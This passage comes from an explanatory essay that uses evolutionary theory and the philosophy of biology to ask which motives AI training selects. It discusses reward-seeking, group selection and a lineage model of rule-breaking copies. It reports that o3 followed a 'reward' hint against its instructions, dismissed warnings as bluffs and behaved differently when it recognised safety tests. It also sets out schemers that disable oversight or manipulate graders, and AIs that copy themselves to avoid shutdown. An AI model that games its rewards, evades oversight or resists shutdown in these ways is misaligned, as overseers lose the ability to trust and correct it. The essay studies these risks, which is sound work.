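This is close to what biologists call neutral drift. In each round, changes that do no harm on the rewarded task are carried along with the copies that score well, but the next round's changes go in a different direction. These changes can still do harm on other tasks. As the researchers trained the model on four tasks in turn, its score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, fell from 77.5% to 73.8% with the evolution strategy and rose slightly with GRPO. On a test of following instructions, however, the model gained two points with the evolution strategy and lost one with GRPO.

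Ba, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Evolution Strategies for LLM Reasoning*, argue that large movement need not cause forgetting. They find that a small share of the changes, the larger ones, produces all the improvement on the task, and they attribute the earlier reports of forgetting to overfitting on small training sets. This is plausible because Abdi's and Hoy's groups both used 200 examples per task, but in Abdi's experiment models trained with GRPO on the same small sets forgot less. Ba and colleagues also report that the evolution strategy raised pass@1 less than GRPO did but left models able to solve more problems in 16 or 32 attempts. Selecting among copies of a model may therefore narrow its range less than selecting among its answers.

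### A lineage that divides its bets

After training, there may be millions of copies of a model, and what happens to them depends on users, companies and regulators. *Alignment by Socialization* (Brennan, Lo and Zhao, 2026) models these copies as an evolving population. In each generation, every copy chooses between completing its task and obeying a rule of conduct that conflicts with the task. The environment then rewards one of the two actions. Each copy that took the rewarded action produces m copies for the next generation, and the others produce none.

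Suppose the environment rewards the task in 80% of generations and good conduct in 20%. A copy that always does the task gets its reward 80% of the time, which is the best any single copy can do. But if every copy does this, the lineage dies out the first time the environment rewards conduct. A lineage in which a share f of the copies does the task grows by a factor of mf in a task generation and m(1 − f) in a conduct generation. Over a long period, its typical growth per generation is

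m × f^0.8 × (1 − f)^0.2

The logarithm of this has slope 0.8/f − 0.2/(1 − f), which is zero at f = 0.8, so the lineage grows fastest when the proportions of its copies match the environment's frequencies.

| Share of copies doing the task | Chance of reward for a random copy | Typical growth per generation |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 0.50m |
| 80% | 68% | 0.61m |
| 95% | 77% | 0.53m |
| 100% | 80% | Extinction |

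The lineage whose copies succeed most often does worst, even though its expected size grows fastest, at 0.8m per generation. That average comes from the increasingly rare cases in which no conduct generation has occurred yet. After ten generations, only about 11% of such lineages still exist.

The 80/20 split depends on all copies facing the same conditions. If each copy has its own user, and the users judge independently, then in every generation 80% of the copies that do the task succeed, so the lineage does best by always doing the task, without hedging. Brennan and colleagues calculate that if the whole lineage shares its conditions in half of the generations, the best share of copies doing the task is 88%.

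The split in this model also depends on copies that break the rule leaving no descendants in a conduct generation. If they still leave 10% as many as copies that obey it, the best share of rule-breaking copies rises to 89%. If they leave 20% or more, the lineage grows fastest by never obeying the rule, even though the environment rewards obedience in a fifth of generations. The split may therefore not hold for software, because a developer can restore a withdrawn model from a saved file, and a company usually loses only some of its customers in a scandal.

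Brennan and colleagues also consider copies that learn from experience and pass on what they have learned. Such a lineage chooses actions according to how often each has earned a reward. Suppose conduct is rewarded for 10,000 generations, and the lineage then enters a test environment that rewards only the task. It takes roughly 10,000 rounds there before it chooses the task more often than not, but it has an even chance of breaking the rule within about the first 118. Experiments with small networks illustrate how much the training target and memory matter. Whether language models behave this way is unknown.

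### When the best individuals make the worst group

In this model, one copy's choice never harms another copy. When members of a group do affect each other, selecting the best individuals and selecting the best groups can have opposite effects. The Price equation can separate the two if the "parents" are groups, because the transmission term then includes selection among their members. For groups of equal size whose members' offspring resemble them, the equation becomes

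w̄ Δz̄ = Cov(W, Z) + E[Cov(w, z)]

Here W is a group's average number of offspring and Z is its average trait value. The first term measures selection between groups, and the second measures selection within groups, averaged across them.

Suppose a farmer keeps eight hens in two cages. In the first cage, one aggressive hen leaves five chicks and three peaceful hens leave four each. In the second, three aggressive hens leave two chicks each and one peaceful hen leaves one. Aggressive hens leave more chicks than peaceful ones in both cages, so the within-group term is positive, at 0.19. But the cage with more aggressive hens produces far fewer chicks, so the between-group term is −0.31. The sum is about −0.125. Dividing it by the average of three chicks per hen shows that the share of aggressive birds falls by about four percentage points, from 50% to 46%.

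A breeder can change this result by selecting whole cages instead of individual hens. The most productive hen in each cage is aggressive, but most hens in the more productive cage are peaceful.

In 1996, the geneticist William Muir reported an experiment on laying hens, which often injure or kill each other by pecking when they share crowded cages. Muir kept hens in family groups and chose which families to breed from by how well the whole group survived and laid. Within a few generations, yearly mortality fell from 68% to under 10%, and eggs per hen housed rose from 91 to 237. In related tests, a commercial strain bred for individual egg production died at much higher rates in shared cages than Muir's birds. The commercial strain had a different ancestry, so this comparison isolates the effect of the selection method less well than an experiment that applied both kinds of selection to one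 flock. Muir's groups were also families, so he was selecting for shared genes as well as for the way hens lived together.

The between-group term in the equation can be positive even when groups do not matter, because cages with more good layers would produce more even if each hen's output depended only on herself. In Muir's case, the evidence that groups mattered is that the hens harmed each other.

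A company that runs teams of AI agents can choose individual agents or whole teams to copy, just as a breeder can select individual animals or whole groups. If it copies the agent that finishes the most tasks in each team, it may favour agents that take the easy tasks or leave broken code for others to fix. If it copies whole teams according to their combined results, any harm an agent does to its teammates' results also reduces its own chance of being copied.

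### Natural selection or domestication

In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, Hendrycks (2023) argues that competition will favour AIs with undesirable traits. He reasons that natural selection operates wherever systems compete and vary, and that selfish species usually have an advantage over species that are altruistic towards others. AIs that pursue their own interests with little regard for humans may therefore be the ones that last. Companies and armed forces would drive the process, because those that held back for safety would fall behind their rivals.

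*An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), which draws on Hendrycks's paper, uses "selfish" for traits that expand AIs' influence at the expense of humans, whatever the AI is trying to do. An AI that helps people build a more intelligent but less interpretable successor counts as selfish, because humans lose some control. Successful AIs gain influence by spreading widely, so the disputed part of the claim is that they gain it at human expense. Even if they do, it doesn't follow that they want anything for themselves.

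The philosophers Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich reply in *The Selfish Machine?* (2025) that the development of AI looks more like domestication. They accept that it can meet the minimal conditions for natural selection, but use Godfrey-Smith's work to argue that evolution becomes less Darwinian as intelligent agents direct it more. Wolves that tolerated people became dogs because people decided which animals to keep, not because these wolves outcompeted others in the wild. Developers can likewise favour docile and obedient models, even in a ruthless market.

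Laying hens are domesticated too, and their breeders had good reason to want birds that didn't kill each other, but selecting for individual egg production didn't produce them. Domestication therefore protects people from harmful traits only if the breeder's measure of success includes the harm. Muir's results also support Boudry and Friederich, because the harm fell sharply within a few generations once he changed the measure.

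Developers can easily see some harmful traits, such as rudeness, and customers will help remove them. Developers may miss a fault that appears only in rare situations or when many agents interact, and then choosing between models will not reliably select against it. Hendrycks's argument is strongest where developers can see a fault but would lose business by fixing it. It is weaker as a prediction about cumulative change, because a company releases only a few major models a year and redesigns each one deliberately. Most differences between successive models come from these design decisions, not from selection among random variants.

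Both sides think the danger would be greater if AIs could copy themselves without human supervision. Boudry and Friederich compare this to domestic animals going feral. Copying would then depend on an AI's ability to obtain computing power and avoid being shut down, and humans would no longer be selecting for docility.

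## Whether reward selects values

Suppose a coding assistant passes nearly all its tests by the end of training. It may care about writing programs that work, passing tests, or getting reward. Or it may want to be released to the public and expect that only high-scoring models will be. Any of these motives could lead it to write the same programs and earn the same scores during training. The claim that reward "selected for" one of them is a claim about causes, and philosophers of biology have argued at length about what such claims mean and how to check them.

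### Selection for and selection of

Elliott Sober, who made the bookkeeping objection with Lewontin, illustrates the problem with a child's toy. *From Toys to Games* (Luque, 2016) describes it as a stack of platforms with holes that get narrower towards the base. Balls of several sizes start at the top, and when a child shakes the toy, only the smallest reach the bottom. The smallest balls are also the green ones, so green balls collect at the bottom even though colour has no effect on how far a ball falls.

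*Fodor's Bubbe Meise Against Darwinism* (Sober, 2008) distinguishes selection of a trait from selection for a trait. There is selection of a trait if the individuals that have it are fitter on average than those that lack it. There is selection for a trait if having it causes individuals to survive and reproduce better than they would with the alternatives present in the population. Sober says that there is selection of green balls but selection for small size. In the field of tall, hairy plants, there was selection of hairiness but selection for height.

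Motives can occur together in the same way as size and colour. An assistant that favours working programs may also like short variable names, and perhaps only the first preference affects its score. But each of the four motives in the opening example could produce the rewarded programs by itself, just as small balls all reach the bottom whether they are made of wood or glass.

Sober defines selection for a trait relative to its alternatives. Suppose the assistant reasons about what would make the program work in 40% of its attempts, reasons about what the grader will check in 10%, and is careless in the other 50%. Both kinds of reasoning earn 0.9 on average, and carelessness earns 0.3. Reward therefore selects for each kind of reasoning over carelessness, but not for either kind over the other. As with the two equally good kinds of repair, the outcome then depends on the starting shares.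 Under the replicator equation, as careless attempts die out, reasoning about the program approaches 80% of attempts and reasoning about the grader approaches 20%. *Toy models of initialisation effects on RL dynamics*, an analysis of a simplified learner by the research group Geodesic, likewise finds that the solution a model learns can depend on the strategies it tries at the start.

The toy misleadingly makes selection look like a filter, as Luque objects. One type can spread by breeding faster while no other type disappears, as with the bacteria in plentiful broth. Similarly, a motive can become more influential in training while others remain in the network and may have more effect on behaviour in some other situation.

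### Fodor's objection

The philosopher Jerry Fodor denied that the theory of natural selection can support Sober's distinction. In *Against Darwinism*, he discusses frogs that snap at flies. If nearly all the small black things around a frog are flies, then a frog that aims at flies and a frog that aims at small black things catch the same food and leave the same number of offspring. To say which aim selection favoured, a biologist has to say what would have happened if the two frogs had caught different things, for instance in a place where most of the small black things were pellets.

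Fodor asks what could make such a statement true. A breeder's intentions could. If Granny picks zinnias to sell at the market, she is selecting for market value, even if the flowers that sell best also have the most elaborate roots. But nature has no intentions. General laws about which traits win could also make it true, but Fodor thinks there are none, because whether an animal does better by being large or small depends on its other traits and its surroundings. He concludes that natural selection cannot explain why populations have the traits they do.

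Sober replies that selection-for is a causal notion, so the facts about causes settle what is selected for. Fodor accepts that the toy sorts by shape or size because of how it is built, and Sober sees no reason why mechanisms in nature can't do the same. Dependence on circumstances doesn't rule out laws either, since a law can mention the circumstances. One of Sober's examples comes from the biologist Ronald Fisher's work on sex ratios. If mating is random, sons and daughters take the same resources to raise, and males outnumber females, then there is selection for producing daughters.

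When two traits occur together, experiments can identify which one causes an effect. Sober (2010), in *Natural Selection, Causality, and Laws*, compares the problem with finding out whether the whisky or the ice in a drink makes people tipsy, which we can do by serving each without the other. Hearts pump blood and make a thumping noise. To find out which helps an animal survive, a biologist could muffle the noise in some animals and stop the pumping in others. Geneticists do something similar when they disable one of two genes that always occur together. *On Fodor on Darwinian Evolution* also argues that reproductive success can favour one of two linked traits without any mind to choose between them.

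Sober's reply is even stronger for the behaviour that training rewards than it is in biology, because engineers can give the grader a program that passes the tests but doesn't work and see what it scores. Trainers, unlike nature, have intentions, but these don't enter the update rule. Granny's intentions determine what is selected for only because she picks the flowers herself. If trainers want working programs and the grader checks three test cases, training selects for passing those three cases.

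Fodor's separate objection about mental states is harder to answer. He points out that beliefs and desires with different contents can have the same effects, so their effects on fitness can't show which of them selection favoured. He compares this with the old problem for behaviourism that different mental states can produce the same behaviour and therefore the same reinforcement. *It Got Eaten*, a response in the London Review of Books to a later book that Fodor wrote with Massimo Piattelli-Palmarini, warns that either behaviourism or Darwinism could fail without the other failing, but for a trained network the comparison with reinforcement is the one that matters.

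Fodor is right that a motive can't be identified from a record of actions and scores alone, but the network may still have one motive rather than another. Two motives that lead to the same action in one situation often lead to different actions in another, so researchers can change the situation and see what the network does.

### What varied training can separate

In an early demonstration, Langosco and colleagues trained an agent, represented as a mouse, to find cheese in a maze. During training, the cheese was always in the upper right corner. When the researchers moved it, the mouse kept going to the upper right. Going to the corner and going to the cheese had earned the same reward throughout training, so reward had not favoured either over the other.

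The same change during training would have made the rewards for cheese-seeking and corner-seeking differ. Suppose the cheese is outside the corner in 10% of the mazes, and the mouse gets nothing when it goes to the wrong place. Cheese-seeking then earns 1.0 on average and corner-seeking 0.9. If the two start out equally common and follow the replicator equation, cheese-seeking becomes a hundred times as common as corner-seeking after about 46 units of time. If the cheese is outside the corner in only 1% of the mazes, this takes ten times as long. A few unusual cases can correct a learned motive, but it may take a long training run.

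Even after the designers move the cheese, the mouse might be looking for anything yellow, or for whatever ends the attempt. The designers could separate these motives from a desire for cheese by adding yellow objects that earn nothing and then changing how attempts end, but they can only do this for motives they have thought of. More varied training can remove such narrow substitutes for the intended goal, but not a desire for reward itself. However the mazes vary, a mouse that wants reward and can work out what earns it will do at least as well as a mouse that wants cheese.

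To detect reward-seeking, researchers have to give the model a choice between finishing the task and getting the reward. They also have to avoid training on the result, because an update would strengthen whichever motive led to the reward.

*A Toy Environment For Exploring Reasoning About Reward* reports a test of this sort on OpenAI's reasoning model o3. The researchers compared versions saved at different stages of the reward-based training meant to make o3 more capable. The model had to output a number. A hint in a field labelled "reward" indicated, against the direct instructions, that an odd number would score. The later version followed the hint more often than the earlier one.

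The researchers then changed one feature at a time. The model did not exploit the hint when they renamed the field "cost", "loss" or "evaluation", but it increasingly did when they used "score" or "grade" as training went on. The version from late in training also worked out a hint written in a notoriously hard-to-read programming language. It still sometimes followed the hint after being told that this was misaligned and unwanted, and after being warned that people would review its reasoning. In some of these cases, it reasoned that the warning was probably a bluff.

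These tests are good evidence that signs of reward influenced the late version's behavior in this setting, and that the effect didn't depend on one particular wording. They don't show whether it valued a high score for its own sake or as a means to something else, and a researcher on the project writes that the team cannot tell. Honesty tests might normally help, but this model reasoned at such length about the purpose of every test that its answers fit almost any interpretation.

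Discussing these results, a critic argued that a model with a long-term plan would not give itself away with such a crude trick. The researcher replied that the model might reasonably expect its developers to release it anyway, and that it often convinced itself it would not be caught. The released version of o3, which had also had safety training, followed the hints less often. But o3 sometimes recognises safety tests and behaves differently in them, so the lower rate may overstate how much its motives had changed. The evidence comes from one artificial task and one model, so we can infer little from it about how common such motives are.

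### Motives that cause their own selection

The behavioural selection model, proposed by AI safety researchers, is a causal account of which motives could survive training. It starts with a diagram of the possible consequences of an AI's actions. On one path, the AI might write a program that passes the tests and earns a high reward, which leads to an update that strengthens the disposition behind the program. That disposition then influences what the AI does after training. The model predicts that a disposition is more likely to have this later influence if the actions it produces during training contribute more to that influence.

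Several quite different dispositions meet this condition. They differ in which part of the path they aim at:

| Disposition | What it aims for | Why it does well in training | What it might do afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| A collection of narrow drives | Things that usually come before reward, such as passing visible tests or pleasing the user | Training has fitted the drives to its tasks | Keep the same habits, even where they no longer make sense |
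| A reward-seeker | A high score | It does whatever the grader rewards | Find new ways to get a high score, including ones nobody intended |
| A schemer | Some long-term goal, which could be almost anything | High scores keep it in place until it has more power | Disable oversight or influence the training of later models |

If one way of acting earns the most reward, the highest-scoring version of each disposition acts that way during training. All three exploit a faulty test whenever they can. An assistant that cared only about working programs would refuse to do so, and would score lower. Under the behavioural selection model, the motive the trainers wanted is therefore less likely wherever the grader has faults that an assistant can find.

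It does not show which of the other three to expect, although they carry very different risks. A narrow habit of writing programs to fit the visible tests might be a nuisance in new situations, but it is unlikely to turn into a clever plan. A capable reward-seeker could use its abilities to manipulate the people who grade it. Seeing a model exploit its tests is therefore not enough to tell how dangerous it is. Similarly, people differ in how much they want status, adventure or children, and although selection favoured each of these desires in some of our ancestors, they lead to quite different lives today.

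The model also assumes that training can strengthen a disposition as a whole. As with the three ways of cheating on tests, researchers would need evidence that a network contains one general motive and not several separate habits. Shared parameters add another difficulty, because training in some situations also changes behavior in others, and these changes can alter a disposition that never caused a rewarded action.

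The model also leaves out how an AI's motives may change when it reflects on them, a larger omission that one of its authors has since acknowledged. Such reflection might be the main influence on what the AI wants. For example, an assistant with separate drives towards neat code and satisfied users might notice that the two conflict and adopt a rule for choosing between them, even if no reward had selected that rule. Cultural change, which accounts for much of what people want, is also missing from the model. An AI's motives could change in a similar way after training if its copies pass ideas to one another, keep memories or gain control over their own learning.

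### Turner and Pope on what reward does

Alex Turner, an AI alignment researcher, argued in 2022 that trained systems do not generally end up pursuing reward. His argument was mainly about policy-gradient methods such as REINFORCE and PPO. He defined a reward optimiser as a system that reliably chooses reward over a finished task when it can have only one of them.

Suppose a person trains a robot to put litter in a bin by pressing a button that rewards it. The robot's network is processing litter and bins as it works, so the updates strengthen its tendencies to notice litter and pick it up. The robot may later learn that the button causes these updates, but that knowledge alone gives it no reason to press the button, because training has never strengthened a desire to do so. If it has come to value tidy streets, it has a reason not to press the button, since the resulting updates might make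 it do that instead of picking up litter. Similarly, many people avoid a drug because they know it would be rewarding enough to change what they care about.

Turner argues that even though training selects policies with high reward, it doesn't follow that they will probably want reward, because training also selects for whatever else goes with high reward. If the robot gets a reward only when it reaches a certain object, and that is the only red object around, then policies that want to reach red things do as well as policies that want reward. Natural selection likewise favoured genetic success without producing animals that have it as their goal. In Sober's terms, selection of policies that receive reward does not imply selection for wanting it.

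This argument refutes the claim that training must produce reward-seekers. Turner's stronger claim, that training will seldom produce them, assumes that the learner has few thoughts about reward for early training to strengthen. But a language model has already been trained on text about graders and reinforcement learning before it receives its first reward. In 2025 Turner acknowledged missing this and accepted that training might well strengthen such thoughts, which makes the question empirical. The results with o3 support that concession, but not the conclusion that reward-seeking is the usual outcome.

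*Shard Theory* describes what might develop instead, using the example of a baby who happens to get a lollipop into its mouth. The sugar triggers a reward in the brain, which strengthens whatever was active just before, such as reaching for bright red discs. If crying brings the lollipop closer, the reward strengthens crying too. Over time, such reactions join into larger drives, or "shards", each active in certain situations. An adult might then have many values, with decisions that are compromises among them, and some values might sometimes prevent another from growing.

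The theory explains why someone might avoid a career that would make them more selfish, but it was proposed as a research programme and there is still little evidence for it. *Shard Theory* acknowledges that it has no good account of how people get better at learning from their mistakes as they grow older, and considers the theory more likely to fail than to succeed. Other researchers think that training favours compact solutions, and that one general planner with a simple goal would be more compact than a large collection of drives. That is possible, but nobody has shown that gradient training favours goals that are simple in this sense. A compact mechanism could also produce different goals in different situations.

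Quintin Pope, who helped develop these ideas, argues that reward measures how strong an update is and should not be treated as the target of training, because reward only scales a REINFORCE update whose direction comes from the action taken. On this view, most of what a network learns comes from the actions it took. Pope cites experiments in offline reinforcement learning, where a learner trains on a fixed record of past behaviour. Some methods still produced good policies when every reward in the record was zero or had its sign reversed.

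Pope's description is accurate for a single update, except that a negative advantage reverses the update's direction. It is less convincing for a whole training run. Suppose two lever machines with no baseline begin with the same series of pulls, but one gets a reward of 1 for pulling left and the other for pulling right. At each pull, the reward determines only the size of the update, which is zero for the unrewarded lever. Yet one machine learns to pull left and the other learns to pull right. They then take different actions, so their rewards have also determined what they will learn from next. Rewards can't have this second effect on a learner with a fixed record, and if the record contains mostly sensible behaviour, copying it may be enough for the learner to behave sensibly.

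Pope also thinks that people draw the wrong lesson from the mouse in the maze. It learned to go to the upper right and kept doing so, which looks inconsistent only if we assume that training had a "true goal" of finding cheese. This is a useful warning against reading the trainers' purpose into the update rule. But following the cheese to its new place would have been just as consistent with the mouse's past, because it had always gone to the cheese. To predict which it will do, we need to know which features of the maze are easiest for the network to learn, or what it has already learned, as well as its history of rewarded actions.

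### A model of when reward-seeking wins

Turner allowed in his essay that training on a wide range of tasks might favour thoughts about reward, because they would help in every task, while each narrow skill would help in only one. *Physics of RL* models a similar idea mathematically. It loosely defines a reward-seeker as a model that habitually reasons about wanting reward across a set of tasks and acts on that reasoning.

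In each task, let p be the share of attempts that involve such reasoning, which is the model's propensity for reward-seeking. These attempts earn a on average, and attempts that rely on narrow skills earn b. The expected reward is

pa + (1 − p)b

The difference a − b is the skill gap. Each of the three quantities is the sigmoid of an underlying number, which training adjusts. If these numbers follow the gradient of expected reward, they change at the following rates:

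propensity: p(1 − p)(a − b)

reward-seeking skill: p × a(1 − a)

narrow skill: (1 − p) × b(1 − b)

The model multiplies each of the two skill rates by that skill's learnability, or how quickly it improves with practice. In the model, a change in one task also produces a smaller change in similar tasks (transfer).

Suppose reward-seeking attempts earn 0.7 and attempts that use a narrow skill earn 0.3, but only 1% of attempts are reward-seeking. Reward-seeking is unlikely to spread far in a single task, because the narrow skill gets 99% of the practice and soon catches up. The parameter that controls the propensity for reward-seeking rises at a rate of about 0.004, while the one that controls the narrow skill rises at about 0.21. Reward-seeking can still win in a single task if the narrow skill improves slowly enough, or if the reward-seeking skill improves very quickly, even if both earn the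 same reward at the start.

Adding tasks can change the outcome. To make the calculation simple, keep the reward-seeking skill fixed at 0.7 and set the narrow skill's learnability to 1. Suppose that the propensity transfers fully between N similar tasks, while narrow skills don't transfer at all. The propensity's underlying number then rises N times as fast, and the narrow skill in each task still has to improve by itself. Dividing one rate by the other and integrating gives the share of reward-seeking when the narrow skill catches up:

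| Number of tasks | Share of attempts that involve reward-seeking |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1.01% |
| 50 | 3.4% |
| 70 | 32% |
| 100 | Nearly 100% |

The change is abrupt because once reward-seeking becomes common, the learner samples it more often, which speeds up its growth, and practices the narrow skills less. In this example, reward-seeking takes 72 tasks to reach a majority. It takes 698 if only 0.1% of attempts involve reward-seeking at the start, and 8 if 10% do. A tenfold drop in the initial propensity therefore requires roughly ten times as many tasks.

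*Physics of RL* finds the same kind of relationship in the full model, where plotting the number of tasks needed against the initial propensity on logarithmic scales gives a nearly straight line. The pattern also appeared in simulations with up to 10,000 tasks that differed in difficulty and similarity. Those simulations assumed that reward-seeking improves performance on average and transfers no worse than narrow skills. The exact numbers of tasks mean little, because *Physics of RL* adjusted the distances between tasks to bring the results into a convenient range.

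Reward-seeking reaches a majority in the simplified example mostly because it transfers across tasks and narrow skills do not. If narrow skills also transferred fully, they would improve N times as fast too, and reward-seeking would peak at 1.01% however many tasks there were. If the propensity transferred at half strength and narrow skills not at all, reward-seeking would need 142 tasks to reach a majority instead of 72. The prediction that varied training encourages reward-seeking therefore depends largely on how well thoughts about reward transfer compared with other skills, which nobody has measured for this purpose.

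*Physics of RL* presents its model as untested. The model assumes that every attempt either involves reward-seeking or doesn't, that the effects of different tasks simply add up, and that getting better at a task in the ordinary way doesn't help a reward-seeker. The last assumption is especially doubtful, since a programmer who wants a high score still benefits from knowing how to program. *Physics of RL* predicts that relaxing this assumption would make reward-seeking more likely to win. A commenter suggested that the model should also include a penalty for each skill. Depending on the sizes of the penalties, this could favour one general skill over many narrow ones, or make reward-seeking unnecessary given the skills the AI already has.

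The proposed test begins with a language model fine-tuned to reason about reward in some of its attempts at tasks where this reasoning helps. Researchers would first train copies on single tasks to measure how quickly the reasoning spreads and how much of it transfers to tasks outside training. They would then train other copies on larger sets of tasks and check whether reward-seeking takes over from a lower starting level. The tests on o3 can't replace this experiment because they compared stages of one training run and did not vary the number of tasks.

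Even if the experiment succeeded, it might not show anything special about reward. Another commenter pointed out that arithmetic also transfers well between tasks, and it has nothing to do with wanting reward. Working out what the user needs is another general habit that could help in many tasks, and it could replace reward-seeking in the model's equations. Varied training would then favour general habits over narrow ones. Reward-seeking would have an advantage over trying to help the user only in tasks where the grader and the user want different things, and its advantage would depend on how many such tasks the training included.

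## What selection can explain about a single trained network

If researchers established that training had selected for reward-seeking in a particular coding assistant, they would know why attempts that involved reward-seeking became more common. Philosophers of biology disagree about whether selection can ever explain the traits of an individual, so it is unclear whether the researchers would also know why this assistant has the motive.

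### Sober's classroom

Elliott Sober raised the doubt in *The Nature of Selection* (1984) with the example of a classroom that admits only children who read well. The admission rule explains why everyone in the room reads well, but not why Sam, one of the pupils, does, because Sam could read well before he applied and would read just as well if the school had turned him away. To explain Sam's reading, we would have to mention his parents and teachers.

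Sober makes the same claim about natural selection. If birds eat pale moths in a sooty wood, selection explains why most of the moths there are dark, but inheritance and development explain why this moth is dark. Helgeson (2013), in *What selection can and cannot explain*, states the claim precisely, writing that selection can't explain why an organism has its traits "rather than the very same individual having different traits". A different preference in the birds wouldn't have made this moth pale. If they had preferred dark moths, its dark parents might have died before breeding, and it would never have existed. If its parents had bred anyway, it would still have been dark.

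### Neander's reply

The philosopher Karen Neander objected that natural selection is cumulative, unlike the school's selection, which happens once, among children who already exist. In nature, the variants that spread in one generation affect which new variants can arise in the next.

Suppose a trait needs two mutations, each occurring in one birth in a million, and a population has a million births per generation. If the first mutation has no effect and only one individual carries it, the chance that any birth in the next generation will have both is about one in a million. If the first mutation is useful and has spread to the whole population, about one birth in every generation will have both. Selection for the first mutation has made the trait about a million times more likely to appear.

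Sober's defenders can accept this calculation. According to *The Negative View of Natural Selection* (Birch, 2012), they hold that selection can explain how common a kind of trait is and how it originated, but not why any particular individual has it. Neander's point about origins therefore holds even if Sober is right about individuals. It also applies to training, because rewarding single steps can make long solutions common even if the base model almost never produced them.

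### Could this moth have been pale?

Neander and others also argued that selection can explain an individual's traits because it affects who that individual's parents are. If selection had favoured pale moths, perhaps this very moth would have had pale parents. The argument requires rejecting origin essentialism, the view that an organism could not have had different parents. Witteveen (2019), in *Natural Selection and Contrastive Explanation*, replies that defenders of the argument must also say which moth in the imagined history would be this one, and show that the change in selection would have caused it to be born to pale parents. He finds no theory that does either.

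Birch accepts origin essentialism for the sake of argument but questions Sober's test. Under this test, selection helps explain why the moth is dark rather than pale only if selection for paleness would have made it pale. Birch gives the example of a traveller who can't get from London to Paris because of leaves on the line and a drivers' strike. Neither clearing the leaves nor ending the strike would alone have got the traveller to Paris, so both causes fail the test even though both help explain the delay.

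Birch thinks the same thing happens with moths. If birds would have eaten any pale parents before they could breed, pale parents would not have produced a pale-winged version of this moth, so the parents' genes also fail the test. Since those genes obviously help explain the moth's colour, Birch concludes that the test is too strict.

Birch prefers a procedure from the philosopher Michael Strevens, in which we take the most plausible story where things turned out differently and identify what had to change. If an insect that resembles a stick had resembled a leaf instead, its ancestors would have needed different mutations. They would also have needed different selection, because the selection that actually occurred would have removed the half-stick, half-leaf forms in between, so selection belongs in the explanation. Birch adds that without it, we could know everything about how a chameleon's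 tongue develops and still be unable to explain why the tongue suits catching insects.

Witteveen replies that the question "why is this moth dark rather than pale?" assumes that the moth exists. In Birch's stories, the change in selection only allows the individual to be born. Given that it exists, inheritance, mutation and development determine its colour. This seems right, but it makes Sober's claim narrower than it first sounds. Someone who is curious about a chameleon's tongue usually wants to know how animals with such tongues came to exist, and selection can help to answer that.

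In *Organismic Traits and the Explanatory Scope of Natural Selection*, Cheng agrees that the two sides often answer different questions, but argues that Sober's claim has exceptions in symbiosis, horizontal gene transfer and selection at the level of genes. In horizontal transfer, for example, a living bacterium can take up a gene from a neighbour. If selection has made that gene common among its neighbours, selection may have changed which genes that bacterium carries.

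### The same network with different rewards

A network in training is more like the bacterium than the moth, because it exists before the rewards arrive and persists while they change it. Engineers can train two copies of the same starting network with different rewards. The lever machine, for example, learns to prefer whichever lever they reward. The same machine would have preferred a different lever under different rewards, so reward passes even the strict test that Birch rejects.

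Reward can therefore help explain why a particular network has a trait, but the explanation need not be selection in Sober's sense. Witteveen discusses an example from the philosopher Tim Lewens, in which a trait develops normally only if enough of an animal's neighbours have it, and selection keeps enough of those neighbours around. Under different selection, the animal would have grown up differently. Witteveen classes this as a developmental explanation with selection as one component, because the animal gets its trait through development.

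His classification suits training well. Some attempts receive more reward than others, and the update then changes the network that made them. The explanation has to include both the reward and everything that determines how this network responds to an update. Sober's classroom still fits a company that trains ten assistants and keeps the one it likes best, because choosing one changes none of them.

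### Two kinds of change

In a 1983 essay for The New York Review of Books, Richard Lewontin distinguished variational change from transformational change. In variational change, a collection changes because some kinds of member persist and reproduce while others die out. When farmers sprayed DDT, sensitive houseflies died and resistant ones bred, so the species became resistant. In transformational change, a collection changes because every member goes through a similar change. Stars evolve this way, and the Harvard class of 1950 gets greyer because each of its members does.

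Explaining the resistance of houseflies requires knowing which flies left offspring. A record of which stars survived would not help an astronomer much in explaining the stars, because that requires knowing how a single star burns its fuel.

A single network has no rivals, so any change in it is transformational, meaning that the network itself changes rather than the mix of networks in a population. The network's attempts are more like a population under selection, because a finished attempt never changes, and training makes some kinds of attempt more common than others.

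Both descriptions of the network are correct, but the causes run in the opposite direction from those in the flies. Individual births and deaths change the fly population, whereas a change in the network's parameters changes the frequencies of its attempts. The replicator equation can describe the frequencies in both cases, but for a network it leaves out the parameter change that produces them. That change can also affect behaviour in situations where the network has made no attempts, because the same parameters are used across situations. A record of rewards is therefore like a list of surviving flies, while the question about a single network is closer to the one about a star. Answering it requires the update rule and the structure of the network.

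### Copying inside a brain

Selection can explain an individual's traits more directly if the individual contains a population, such as the cells of the immune system. The body recombines pieces of DNA in a partly random way to make a great variety of immune cells, and the cells that recognise an invader multiply. Selection among a person's cells explains why that person is immune, even to substances that none of their ancestors met.

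Hamidi and Deacon (2026), in *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light*, suggest that something similar may happen in brains. They recount that Gerald Edelman, a leading figure in establishing the theory of selection among immune cells, proposed a comparable theory of the brain called neural Darwinism, which few researchers adopted. They draw on Darwinian neurodynamics, a later version developed by Eörs Szathmáry and colleagues, in which patterns of neural activity multiply. One group of neurons might copy a neighbouring group's pattern, possibly with errors, so the brain could contain a changing population of patterns without growing new cells.

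Hamidi and Deacon's most concrete evidence of copying is a computer simulation that Czégel and colleagues published in 2021. It contains a population of small recurrent networks, whose activity feeds back into itself. Each network produces a sequence of activity that stands for a proposed solution to a problem. The sequences spread to neighbouring networks according to how good their solutions are. Hamidi and Deacon suggest that such sequences could also stand for movements or even reward functions, in which case selection within one lifetime could shape what an animal finds rewarding.

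The simulation shows that suitably arranged networks can support copying, variation and selection. But the networks were designed with that arrangement, so the simulation is not evidence that brains have it. Some of the other theories that Hamidi and Deacon cite don't obviously involve copying. In one, the brain represents several possible actions, which compete until one wins and the animal performs it. This is selection only in the sense of choosing one option from several. Hamidi and Deacon describe their own account as largely conceptual, and they acknowledge that they have not shown how a Darwinian process would get started in a brain.

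There is even less reason to expect such a population in an ordinary artificial network. Gradient training calculates a change for each parameter and doesn't copy successful parts of the network into other places. To show that a network contains a population, researchers would have to find patterns that it copies with occasional variations, and show that it copies the more useful ones more often. A language model's written reasoning might sometimes qualify, for instance when the model drafts several plans and repeats the best one with small changes. But those plans are lost when the attempt ends unless an update changes the parameters, and that change is again transformational.

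### Training as a random draw

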